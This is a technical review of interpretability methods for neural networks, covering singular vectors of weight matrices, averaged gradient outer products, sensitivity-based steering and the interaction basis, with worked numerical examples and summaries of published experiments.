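- One query feature goes with several key features. If the head should respond equally to y₁ and y₂ whenever x₁ is present, and the features are evenly spread, Ω is a multiple of x₁(y₁ + y₂)ᵀ. Its key-side singular vector is then the sum of the two features and aligns with neither. All the experiments used one-to-one pairs.

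Many recent models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the query-key matrix changes with the distance between two tokens. In a version of the small model with this rotation, four pairs aligned with the singular vectors of the zero-distance matrix, including three that didn't depend on position and one that did.

### Attention scores in Pythia and GPT-2

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment instead. If singular vectors match features, and only a few relevant features are present in two tokens, then only a few singular pairs should contribute to the attention between those tokens. They subtracted the average score of the other keys from the score of the attended key and split this relative score into one term for each singular pair. In the example above, the relative score of the first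 key is 10, and all of it comes from the second pair.

They applied this to 12 heads of Pythia-160M, an open model with saved training checkpoints, on one sentence of the indirect object task. The terms became much more concentrated during training. For most of these heads, one to four terms were enough to reach the relative score. In GPT-2, over 128 prompts, the number needed was also usually small but varied between heads. The largest terms often came from pairs with some of the smallest gains.

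As a control, they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the gains, and the concentration disappeared. This is good evidence that the singular basis suits these heads better than an arbitrary one, and it rules out the explanation that a few large gains dominate the sum.

The count of one to four can understate how many terms are large, because it is the smallest number of terms whose sum equals or exceeds the total. If the terms are 6, 5, −4 and −3, the total is 4 and the count is one, although the other three terms are also large. The measure of concentration uses absolute values, which avoids this problem. But neither measure shows that each direction is a feature. In the case of one query feature and two key features, the score is as concentrated as possible because it has only one term, but the key direction is a mixture of the two key features.

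### Selecting directions with learned masks

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi looked for the directions that a whole task needs. They took the SVD of every query-key, value-output, MLP input and MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small, after adding an extra coordinate to include the biases. They then multiplied each gain by a mask value between 0 and 1, and trained the mask values to minimise

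KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The first term measures the change in the model's predictions, and the second pushes the mask values towards zero. Outside the query-key matrices, a suppressed direction took its input from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, rather than being removed, so that later layers still received typical activations.

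The three tasks were the indirect object task, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing a phrase such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that the second year is later. A direction counted as kept if its mask value ended above 0.01.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Same prediction as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 70%, 79% | 77% |
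| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | not applicable | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 75%, 77% | 86% |

The pronoun result is the strongest. In the year task, two thirds of the predictions changed, but each prompt has several correct years, so a changed answer could still be right. The ranks of the matrices add up to about 37,000, so these percentages mean the masks kept roughly 3,200, 1,800 and 1,200 directions, which is many for three very narrow tasks.

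The learned masks preserved the predictions better than masks that kept the directions with the largest gains or a random selection of directions. These baselines test which singular directions to keep, but not whether singular directions are the right ones to choose from. Testing that would require training masks over a randomly rotated basis of each matrix, as in the control for Pythia.

### Whether each direction is a feature

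The evidence that a kept direction stands for one thing is more mixed. The clearest cases in *Beyond Components* come from one head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, already known as a mover head. One of its singular pairs gave names an average score of +3.5 and action words −4.4. Another responded strongly to names, and usually more to their first mention than their second. A third picked out the first token of the text, as similar pairs did in other heads and tasks. But the prompts follow a few templates in which names and verbs appear in predictable positions, so some of these interpretations might not hold on ordinary text.

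By contrast, five singular pairs of another head in the same layer had mask values of 1 on the year task, and each gave its highest score to the same year token in 73 to 100% of prompts. The head may represent several facts about this token or hold copies of one signal. A single feature that lies diagonally across the five singular directions would also produce this result.

The pronoun task shows that a direction can be easy to interpret but irrelevant to the task. One write direction in the last layer had a gain of 22 and a token list full of feminine pronouns, but its average activation was nearly the same on prompts about men (0.76) and women (0.77), and its mask value fell almost to zero. A direction in layer 10 had a gain of only 9, but its activation averaged −0.27 for men and 0.65 for women, and the mask kept it in full.

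To test the pronoun directions that the masks kept, the researchers replaced the directions' activations with the averages for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the size of the change raised these figures to 100% and 67%. The researchers added the change directly to the final residual stream, so much of the effect follows from the directions' token scores, as it did for the "fire" direction of Millidge and Black. They note as a limitation that the link between singular directions and meaningful subroutines lacks formal justification.

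The other 2026 paper on SVD, Xue and Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, reports that its analysis of GPT-2's MLP layers finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a separate dictionary, since it needs no training. This result concerns efficiency more than single features. Speed matters in practice, but a fast decomposition may still divide the computation in the wrong places.

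Manvi and Tajreen provide some evidence that the SVD of a whole matrix isn't the only reasonable choice. At nearly every depth of Gemma-2-2B, singular vectors of blocks of columns captured more of a layer's output per direction than those of the whole matrix. In the attention output matrix of layer 18, each block singular vector captured on average 38 percentage points more of the squared output than a random direction did, compared with 10 points for the whole-matrix SVD.

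Much of this advantage comes from not requiring the directions to be orthogonal. With the default settings there are eight directions for each attention output matrix, and eight orthogonal directions can capture at most 12.5% each on average. Directions from different blocks can overlap and capture the same part of the output several times. Manvi and Tajreen also found that taking more than one or two directions per block added little, which again suggests that a few directions are enough to describe much of what a layer writes.

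They do not claim that the directions have human-readable meanings. For MLP layers, the blocks are also arbitrary. Reordering the hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes, but it puts different neurons in each block and so gives different singular vectors.

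## Directions from averaged squared gradients

The eigenvectors of the sensitivity matrix M form a basis that reflects what later layers do with a weight matrix's output, because M averages squared gradients through all those layers. The singular vectors of the weight matrix don't reflect this.

### Active subspaces

This basis comes from outside neural network research. Suppose a simulation turns a list of input settings x into one number q(x), and an engineer wants to know which combinations of settings matter. For this problem, Constantine and co-authors average ∇q∇qᵀ over the inputs in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013), where ∇q is the gradient of q. With a single output, the Jacobian is the gradient written as a row, so this average is M.

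The eigenvectors define a rotation of the input space, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of q along its eigenvector. The directions with large eigenvalues span the active subspace. If all the other eigenvalues are zero, q is constant along their directions, so the engineer can ignore them. In the simplest case, q depends on x only through a single weighted sum a·x. Every gradient is then a multiple of a, so one nonzero gradient gives the direction.

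*Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) traces the averaged outer product to earlier work in statistics, and the term "active subspace" to a PhD thesis by Russi. Russi computed the basis by taking the SVD of a matrix whose columns are the sampled gradients. The basis vectors are therefore also singular vectors, but of a matrix of gradients instead of weights.

Not every function has an active subspace. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends cutting the list of eigenvectors at the largest gap between eigenvalues, because a large gap means that the subspace can be estimated accurately from a random sample of gradients. This accuracy applies only to the subspace as a whole, since eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can still mix, as singular vectors with nearly equal gains can.

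### What later layers add to a weight matrix

If W is the next weight matrix and J′ is the Jacobian of everything after it, the full Jacobian is J = J′W. Averaging JᵀJ over inputs gives

M = WᵀKW

where K is the average of J′ᵀJ′, the sensitivity matrix just after W. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, use this decomposition to compare weights with gradients. If W is the last operation in the network, K is the identity, which gives the earlier result that M equals WᵀW. The same holds, up to a constant, if the later layers respond equally to every direction in W's output.

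Otherwise, the eigenvectors of M can differ from the read directions of W. For example, if W has rows (6, 8) and (4, −3), its strongest read direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the later layers respond only to the sum of W's two outputs, every entry of K is the same. M then has only one direction with a nonzero eigenvalue, (0.89, 0.45), which is 27 degrees from the strongest read direction.

### The neural feature ansatz

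Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training brings the two bases together. Their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form that one then tests) is that WᵀW in a trained layer is proportional to M, which they call the average gradient outer product. Later versions allow a power:

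WᵀW ∝ Mˢ

The exponent s is often set to 1/2, as in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024). Raising M to a positive power changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors or their order, so under any version of the ansatz the read directions of W would be the gradient directions. An analyst could then find the gradient directions from W alone, without any data.

In the simplest case, a first layer W starts at zero and trains on a single example x. Every update adds a multiple of xᵀ to each row of W, so W responds only to the direction of x. The gradient of the output with respect to the input therefore also points along x, which makes both WᵀW and the averaged gradient outer product multiples of xxᵀ. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz in this case and a few other restricted settings.

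They tested it more widely by correlating the entries of the two matrices. In the first layer of networks that classified faces from the CelebA dataset, the correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998 on four tasks. Across 121 tabular-data tasks, the median was above 0.85. In the deeper layers of a face classifier with only 64 units per layer, the correlation was above 0.78. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) reports high correlations in the image models AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, with M computed from patches of each layer's input.

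For the tabular tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted the initial weights from the trained weights before computing WᵀW, to isolate what the network learned. Interpretability researchers use the full weight matrix, which also includes the random initial weights, so the correlation can be lower for that matrix.

First-layer directions in an image model are also easier to interpret than deeper ones, because they lie in the input space and can be viewed as images. The top eigenvectors of the two matrices looked the same and highlighted relevant parts of the face. In a network that detected lipstick, both matrices unexpectedly gave high weight to pixels around the eyes. M had correctly identified what the network used, since giving every test face the same lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22.

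### What a high correlation leaves open

Part of the correlation is automatic, because W appears in both WᵀW and WᵀKW. Beaglehole and colleagues measured this effect in a network trained on a simple sum of products. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was 0.93, and it fell to 0.53 when they replaced K's eigenvectors with random ones but kept its eigenvalues. Training had therefore aligned the weights with the later layers, but 0.53 is a fairer baseline than zero.

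A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the eigenvectors match. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives a small counterexample, a network that outputs ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). Its first weight matrix is the identity, so WᵀW is also the identity and weights all directions equally. If the inputs fall equally often in all four quadrants, the gradients are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and M has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Its eigenvectors are the two diagonals, with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, so the ansatz fails for every exponent. Yet the cosine similarity between the two matrices is 0.89. The Pearson correlation, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, is exactly 1 because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change it.

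The example also shows that M is a limited guide to meaning, because the directions with the largest average effect need not match the parts from which the function is built. The network handles x₁ and x₂ separately, and a person would describe it one coordinate at a time, but M ranks the diagonal (1, 1) first because a step along it raises both terms at once.

### Theories of when weights match gradients

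Tansley and colleagues proved that the ansatz holds with exponent 1/L in networks of L linear layers under idealised training. They assume balanced layers, meaning that each layer's read directions and gains match the write directions and gains of the layer before. An input along a direction with gain σ in the first layer is then multiplied by σ at every layer, and by σᴸ in total. The direction's eigenvalue in M is the square of this, σ²ᴸ, and the Lth root is σ², its eigenvalue in WᵀW. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, brings unbalanced layers towards balance during training.

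For nonlinear networks, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the ansatz with an equation that they can prove. When training with weight decay λ has converged, the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero:

λW + average of gfᵀ = 0

Here f is the activation vector entering W, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to Wf. Multiplying by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

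WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (Wᵀg)fᵀ

Since Wᵀg is the gradient of the loss with respect to f, the weights reflect the activations as well as the gradients. M contains only gradients. (The interaction basis combines the two in a different way, through M and G.)

In five-layer networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two sides of this equation generally correlated better at convergence than the two sides of the ansatz. The theorem doesn't cover earlier stages of training, when the correlation was low, and it requires some weight decay. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also suggest why the ansatz usually works. In kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing an input with the training examples, M and a matrix derived from the theorem are sums of the same terms with different coefficients. In a modular arithmetic task, the two sets of coefficients were almost proportional.

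They then constructed a case where the ansatz fails badly. The network learns 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but all except about one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the output responds only to x₁ and x₂, so these dominate M. But x₃ and x₄ dominate WᵀW, because the x₃x₄ term has a coefficient fifty times larger and the network must still fit the rare inputs. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068 for M and 0.994 for the theorem's matrix. The failure comes from the input distribution, since averaging over the rare inputs alone would make x₃ and x₄ dominate M as well.

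In *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that activations, weights and gradients all align with one another in most hidden layers, and that power laws relate them where this alignment breaks down. The neural feature ansatz is one relation within this broader theory. If the alignment were complete, PCA, the SVD and M would all give the same axes.

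### Changes in logits and changes in predictions

M also depends on how one measures a change in the output. If the outputs are a language model's logits, JᵀJ adds up the squared changes in all of them. But raising every logit by the same amount leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and changing the logit of a very unlikely token has little effect. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, instead use

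JᵀFJ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, diag(p) is the diagonal matrix with entries p, and F is the Fisher matrix of the softmax. For a vector d of logit changes, dᵀFd is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. Half of this variance approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions when the changes are small.

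For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The two measures rank the following changes in opposite orders:

| Change in the three logits | Sum of squares | Variance under p |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 3) | 27 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 3) | 9 | 0.09 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 0.99 |

Shafran and Geva tested the approximation on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added random directions to the residual stream at 14 strengths, and the predicted divergence closely tracked the observed one. They then computed the eigenvalues λᵢ of JᵀFJ in individual contexts and summarised them as an effective number of directions, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². The median was 23 to 47, depending on the model, which is 0.7 to 1.2% of the stream's dimensions. It was lowest in early layers.

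The conclusion that only a small subspace affects the output is based on the effective number of directions, which can be low even when many small eigenvalues add up to a large share of the sensitivity. If one eigenvalue is 10 and a hundred others are 0.1, the effective number is about 4, but the hundred directions with small eigenvalues account for half of the total sensitivity.

### Sensitivity and control over concepts

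A sensitive direction does not necessarily promote any particular concept. Shafran and Geva define a concept's expression as the total probability of a set of tokens associated with it. Let r be a vector with 1 for those tokens and 0 for the rest. For a small step v, the change in this probability is approximately a product of three factors:

- Capacity is the standard deviation of the logit changes Jv under p, which equals the square root of vᵀJᵀFJv.
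- Responsiveness is the standard deviation of r under p. It is small if the concept's tokens are very unlikely or already almost certain.
- Alignment is the correlation between r and Jv under p.

The experiment covered 50 concepts and 16,000 texts, using steering directions given by the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the direction suppress its own concept. The formula already implies that all three factors matter for very small steps, so the experiment mainly shows that they still matter for larger ones.

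The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. Shafran and Geva computed it in eight contexts per concept. These directions were nearly orthogonal in early layers, and even in later layers their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 for most of the models. A direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of the alignment of the direction computed in the context itself. A single averaged basis therefore can't contain the best direction for a concept in every context.

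Averaging was still useful for steering. For each concept, Shafran and Geva averaged JᵀFJ over texts and nearby output positions, and kept the leading 128 eigenvectors. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that detects the concept along one direction, and required that direction to lie in the span of these eigenvectors. The median steering score was higher than with unrestricted probes by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

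The restricted probes often only matched the difference between average activations, which is simpler and needs no gradients. Showing that sensitivity itself causes the improvement would also require comparing these probes with ones restricted to the top 128 PCA directions.

### A sensitivity basis in a neutrino model

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) compared the eigenvectors of M with PCA and SAE directions in the same layer. They studied PolarBERT, a transformer trained on simulated data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model condenses each event into a vector of 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses this vector to predict where the neutrino came from.

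They standardised each of the 256 coordinates, so that a step of a given size represents the same number of standard deviations in each. They then computed the head's Jacobian for 8,000 events and averaged JᵀJ. The leading eigenvector was only 5.6 degrees from the one they obtained on a separate set of events, where it accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity.

For individual events, however, the same axis accounted for a median of 0% of the sensitivity and a mean of 14.9%. The two results are compatible because M averages squared Jacobians, so the events with the largest Jacobians dominate it. If one event in a hundred has a Jacobian of size 10 and the rest have size 0.1, that event contributes about 99% of M. An axis can therefore be stable across datasets even when it is irrelevant to the typical input.

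The axis had cosine similarities of 0.62 and 0.52 with the first two PCA directions, so about 65% of its squared length lies in their plane, compared with less than 1% for a random direction in 256 dimensions. This sensitivity axis therefore overlaps with the high-variance directions more than either cosine alone shows, although Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues describe it as clearly distinct from them.

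The axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 or less with every SAE direction that passed the researchers' tests for a physical meaning, such as the one for bright events with little noise. The head made little use of this last direction. Removing it changed the head's error by only 0.03 degrees, whereas replacing the whole vector by its average changed the prediction by 56 degrees. Moving along the sensitive axis changed the predicted direction, but the change varied between events and had no simple description.

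A second head, trained on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the direction head's error, gave very different results. Its leading axis differed by only 0.4 degrees between the two sets of events and accounted for a median of 77% of each event's own sensitivity. The axis aligned most closely with a linear probe for the error. Removing the SAE direction for bright, clean events now raised the predicted error substantially.

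Some of this clarity comes from the task. A linear model predicted the error about as well as the second head did, and a linear model with one output has the same gradient for every input. For such a model, M has a single nonzero eigenvalue, as in the simplest active subspace, and its eigenvector is easy to name after the output.

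## The interaction basis and its derivation

The eigenvectors of M depend on the coordinates used for the activations. Rescaling one coordinate and adjusting the next weights to match changes the eigenvectors of M, even though the network still computes the same function. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2024), Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the interaction basis, which avoids this dependence by combining M with the activation Gram matrix G. They derived it by asking which of a network's parameters affect what it computes.

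### Degenerate parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that degenerate parameters, which can change without affecting the network's outputs, obstruct interpretation because any particular set of weights then contains details that have nothing to do with the computation. They describe three sources of degeneracy:

- **Dependent activations.** Suppose two neurons always have the same activation a. A later neuron that gives them weights 3 and 1 receives 4a, and it would receive the same from weights 0 and 4. Each linear dependence of this kind leaves one free direction in the weights for every neuron in the next layer.
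- **Dependent gradients.** Suppose the later layers respond only to the sum of two outputs of a weight matrix. Adding any amount to a weight in one row, and subtracting it from the matching weight in the other row, then changes nothing.
- **ReLUs that fire on the same inputs.** Suppose two ReLU neurons receive p and q, which always have the same sign, and have outgoing weights a and b. Then a·ReLU(p) + b·ReLU(q) equals a·ReLU(p + q) + (b − a)·ReLU(q), so different weights give the same result.

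The interaction basis removes the directions that result from dependent activations and dependent gradients. It does not deal with ReLUs that fire together.

Activations in a real network are almost never exactly dependent, so approximate dependence matters more. If the activations have a typical size of 0.01 along some direction, changing a weight on that direction by 1 changes the next neuron's input by only about 0.01. If errors of that size don't matter, the weight is effectively free to vary.

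### The effective parameter count

To count the parameters that matter, Bushnaq and colleagues adapted singular learning theory, a theory of statistical learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The learning coefficient is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of

ε × d log V(ε) / dε

For the loss w², V(ε) is 2√ε and the coefficient is 1/2. Adding a second parameter that does not affect the loss only multiplies the volume by a constant, so the coefficient remains 1/2. In both cases, twice the coefficient is 1, the number of parameters that affect the loss. The theory predicts that training favours solutions with a low coefficient and that these solutions generalise better.

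The learning coefficient also covers cases that second derivatives miss. For the loss w₁²w₂², either parameter can move away from zero without changing the loss, as long as the other stays at zero. All the second derivatives are zero at the origin, which suggests that neither parameter matters, but twice the learning coefficient is 1.

The ordinary training loss is unsuitable for this purpose. Two networks can have the same average loss while making different mistakes, and a trained network is rarely at an exact minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore defined the behavioural loss, which compares a network that has parameters θ with the original one, whose parameters are θ*:

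L(θ) = average over inputs of ‖y(x; θ) − y(x; θ*)‖²

Here y(x; θ) is the output for input x. The loss is zero at θ*, and any other parameter setting with zero loss gives the same outputs as θ* on the whole dataset.

They also kept ε at a finite value, so that networks with slightly different outputs count as the same. The effective parameter count is twice the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss at this tolerance, and it can depend strongly on ε. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the quartic term dominates when ε is well above 0.0001, and the effective count is about a half. Well below that value, the quadratic term dominates and the count is about 1. How to choose ε is an open problem, though they suggest that the variation between training runs could set the scale.

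### From the loss to G and M

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how steeply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. Every free direction has zero curvature, although the example of w₁²w₂² shows that the reverse is not always true. Since each squared difference in the behavioural loss is zero at θ*, the Hessian there contains only products of first derivatives. For any two weights a and b, its entry is

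2 × average of Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂a)(∂yₖ/∂b)

where k runs over the outputs. Now let p = Wf be the result of multiplying the activation vector f by a weight matrix W. The weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies fⱼ and adds the product to pᵢ, so the chain rule gives

∂yₖ/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂yₖ/∂pᵢ) fⱼ

Each weight's effect is therefore a gradient times an activation. For two weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₐᵦ in the same matrix, the Hessian entry becomes

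2 × average of [fⱼfᵦ · Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂pᵢ)(∂yₖ/∂pₐ)]

Bushnaq and colleagues then made two independence assumptions. They assumed that activations and gradients are independent, so that the average of the product equals the product of the averages. They also assumed that different layers are independent enough to set the Hessian entries between them to zero. The Hessian then splits into separate blocks, one for each weight matrix, with entries

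2 × Gⱼᵦ × Kᵢₐ

where K is the sensitivity matrix just after W, as in the comparison of weights with gradients above. Each eigenvector of a block combines one eigenvector of G with one of K, and its curvature is twice the product of their eigenvalues. The curvature is therefore zero if the activations never extend along the first direction or if later layers never respond to the second.

K describes directions after W, but the basis is for f. Carrying K back through the weights gives M = WᵀKW, which is zero for a direction in f if W maps that direction to zero or to one that has no effect on later layers. The basis should diagonalise both G and M so that an analyst can drop any direction for which either is zero.

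### How well the independence assumptions hold

Activations and gradients can be far from independent. Suppose an activation is 10 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, and the gradient just after the weight that reads it is 0 on that half and 10 on the rest. The weight has no effect, because either the activation or the gradient is zero on every input. But the average squared activation and the average squared gradient are both 50, so the factored formula gives a curvature of 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000 instead of 0. The basis would then keep this direction as an important one.

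Bushnaq and colleagues took both assumptions from work on faster training. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, called the separation of activations from gradients "a major approximation" that is unlikely to be exact under realistic conditions. The approximation was still fairly accurate in the middle layers of a small digit classifier with 20 units per layer. The error would disappear if activations and gradients were jointly Gaussian.

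The assumption about layers has weaker support. In the same classifier, the Fisher information matrix, a close relative of the Hessian, had substantial entries between layers. Only its inverse was roughly confined to weights in the same or adjacent layers. A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, but the flattest directions dominate the inverse. The result therefore supports treating flat directions as local to a layer more strongly than it supports treating steep ones that way.

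In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested these approximations for estimating how much each training example influenced a prediction, using small networks that classified 8 × 8 images of digits. Most of the error came from how much curvature the factored formula assigns to each direction, which a common correction recomputes while keeping the directions. This result suggests that the factored formula may be a better guide to which directions matter than to how much they matter, although the test concerned influence estimates, not interpretability.

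### Whitening and rotation

G and M usually have different eigenvectors, so no single rotation diagonalises both. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore rescale the activations before rotating them:

1. Write G as UᵀDU, where the rows of U are the PCA axes and D is the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. Drop any axis with eigenvalue zero and compute f̃ = D^(−1/2)Uf. This whitens the activations, dividing each PCA coordinate by its typical size, so that G becomes the identity matrix.
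2. Express M in the whitened coordinates, which gives M̃ = D^(1/2)UMUᵀD^(1/2).
3. Write M̃ as VᵀΛV, where the rows of V are its eigenvectors and Λ is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. Rotate the whitened activations by V. M becomes Λ, and G remains the identity because a rotation doesn't change the identity.
4. Drop any direction with eigenvalue zero, and multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

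The result is

f̂ = Λ^(1/2) V D^(−1/2) U f

Each eigenvalue in Λ reflects both how much the activations vary along a direction and how sensitive the output is to movement along it. To first order, it is the mean squared change in the output when the activations move along that direction by their typical size. After the last step, it is also the mean square of the corresponding coordinate.

The main text of *Using Degeneracy* divides by the square root in the last step, but its appendix multiplies by it, as does the companion paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, *The Local Interaction Basis*. Both versions keep the same directions. Multiplication is the sensible choice because division would give the largest values to the coordinates that affect the output least.

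### An example in two dimensions

Let W have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let its three results be the network's outputs. The network then outputs its two inputs and their sum. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 4 and 1.

PCA picks the first axis, which has the larger variance. The SVD of W ignores the variances. Since WᵀW has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the top read direction lies at 45 degrees. To find the interaction basis, divide the first coordinate by 2, its standard deviation, and multiply the first column of W by 2 to compensate. The new matrix has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), which gives the whitened sensitivity matrix

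M̃ = [[8, 2], [2, 2]]

Its eigenvalues are 8.61 and 1.39, and its top eigenvector lies at 16.8 degrees in whitened coordinates. The table shows how two changes affect the top direction of each basis.

| Basis | Variances 4 and 1 | Variances 1 and 4 | First coordinate multiplied by 10, W adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0° | 90° | 0° |
| SVD of W | 45° | 45° | about 87° |
| Interaction basis, in whitened coordinates | 16.8° | 73.2° | 16.8° |

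In the last column, the first coordinate is multiplied by 10 and the first column of W is divided by 10, so the network's outputs don't change. W's top read direction moves by about 42 degrees, but the interaction eigenvalues are still 8.61 and 1.39. Each input also keeps its interaction coordinates. For example, the input (2, 1) becomes (20, 1), but its interaction coordinates are still 3.66 and 0.79. PCA happens to be unaffected here, but multiplying the second coordinate by 10 instead would give that coordinate a variance of 100 and turn PCA's top direction by 90 degrees.

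The interaction basis is not orthogonal in the original coordinates. Moving f at 8.6 degrees raises only the first interaction coordinate, and moving it at 121.2 degrees raises only the second. The direction used to compute a coordinate also differs from the direction that changes only that coordinate. For example, the first coordinate is a multiple of the dot product of f with a vector at 31.2 degrees.

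The interaction basis improves accuracy when one keeps only a few coordinates. If an analyst keeps one number for each input and predicts all three outputs from it with the best linear formula, the total mean squared error is 2.00 with PCA's first coordinate, 1.60 with W's top read direction and 1.39 with the first interaction coordinate. The last figure equals the eigenvalue of the dropped direction.

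Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, proved a more general result while trying to simplify simulations of systems such as fluid flows. They used the same two matrices, with the state of the simulation in place of the activations. If the states have a Gaussian distribution, the mean squared error from dropping coordinates is at most a constant times the sum of the dropped eigenvalues, even when the system is nonlinear. No other linear projection with the same number of coordinates gives a smaller bound.

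### Why the coordinates are invariant

The example illustrates a general result. Let R be any invertible matrix, and replace f by Rf and W by WR⁻¹. The product Wf does not change, so neither does anything that follows. The Jacobian J becomes JR⁻¹, and the two matrices change as follows:

G becomes RGRᵀ, and M becomes (R⁻¹)ᵀMR⁻¹

Let S be the matrix that whitens the original activations f, and S′ the matrix that whitens the new activations Rf. The whitened vectors Sf and S′Rf are invertible linear functions of each other, and both have the identity as their Gram matrix. They can therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection Q, so S′Rf = QSf.

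In the new whitened coordinates, the sensitivity matrix is QM̃Qᵀ. It has the same eigenvalues as M̃, and each eigenvector v becomes Qv. The new coordinate along that eigenvector is

(Qv)·(QSf) = v·Sf

which is the old coordinate. Multiplying it by the square root of an unchanged eigenvalue makes no difference, so every input keeps its interaction coordinates. If some directions have zero variance, the same argument applies within the space that the activations span.

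As with singular vectors, each coordinate's sign is arbitrary, and coordinates that share an eigenvalue are determined only up to a rotation among themselves. For example, if W had only the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both inputs had variance 1, M̃ would be the identity and any two perpendicular axes would qualify.

The result covers changes to the layer's coordinates but not to how one measures the output. If the behavioural loss in the example ignored the third output, M̃ would be diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the top direction would move from 16.8 to 0 degrees. Bushnaq and colleagues call their use of squared error arbitrary and suggest that KL divergence may work better for language models. The result also assumes a fixed input distribution, as swapping the variances shows.

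### Deep linear networks

In a network without nonlinearities, the interaction basis makes each transition between layers diagonal. The output is then y = Af, where A is the product of all the remaining weight matrices. In whitened coordinates this becomes

y = Bf̃, where B = AUᵀD^(1/2)

Let PΣV be the SVD of B. The columns of P are the write directions, Σ contains the gains, and the rows of V are the read directions. Since M̃ = BᵀB, V also contains the eigenvectors of M̃, and Λ = Σ². The interaction coordinates are therefore

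f̂ = ΣVf̃ = Pᵀy

The Gram matrix of the output is BBᵀ = PΣ²Pᵀ, so the columns of P are the PCA axes of the output. These axes are the same whichever layer one starts from. Every layer therefore has the same interaction coordinates, and the matrix that takes one layer's coordinates to the next is the identity, provided one chooses the same axes at each layer when eigenvalues repeat. In the example, 3.66 and 0.79 are the coordinates of the output (2, 1, 3) along its PCA axes, and the squares of each set of numbers add up to 14.

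The appendix of *Using Degeneracy* proves this for the local version of the basis, which takes gradients of the next layer's features instead of the final output. The proof works backwards from the last layer and doesn't extend to nonlinear networks, where the Jacobian varies between inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues note in the companion paper that the SVD gives the sparsest interactions for a single input, but they have not proved that the averaged version does so for a whole dataset.

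### From invariant to interpretable

Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that the interaction basis is likely to make a real network more interpretable. Their main reason is that removing parts that don't affect the output should make the rest easier to see. This is plausible for directions that have no effect, but it offers little guidance on which axes to choose among the directions that remain.

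They also prove that, in a suitable representation of a ReLU network, each degree of freedom from dependent activations or from ReLUs that fire together can remove at least one interaction between a pair of directions in adjacent layers. The proof uses a different construction, which they describe as unsuited to approximate dependence. The result does not carry over to the interaction basis, because that basis deals with dependent gradients instead of ReLUs that fire together.

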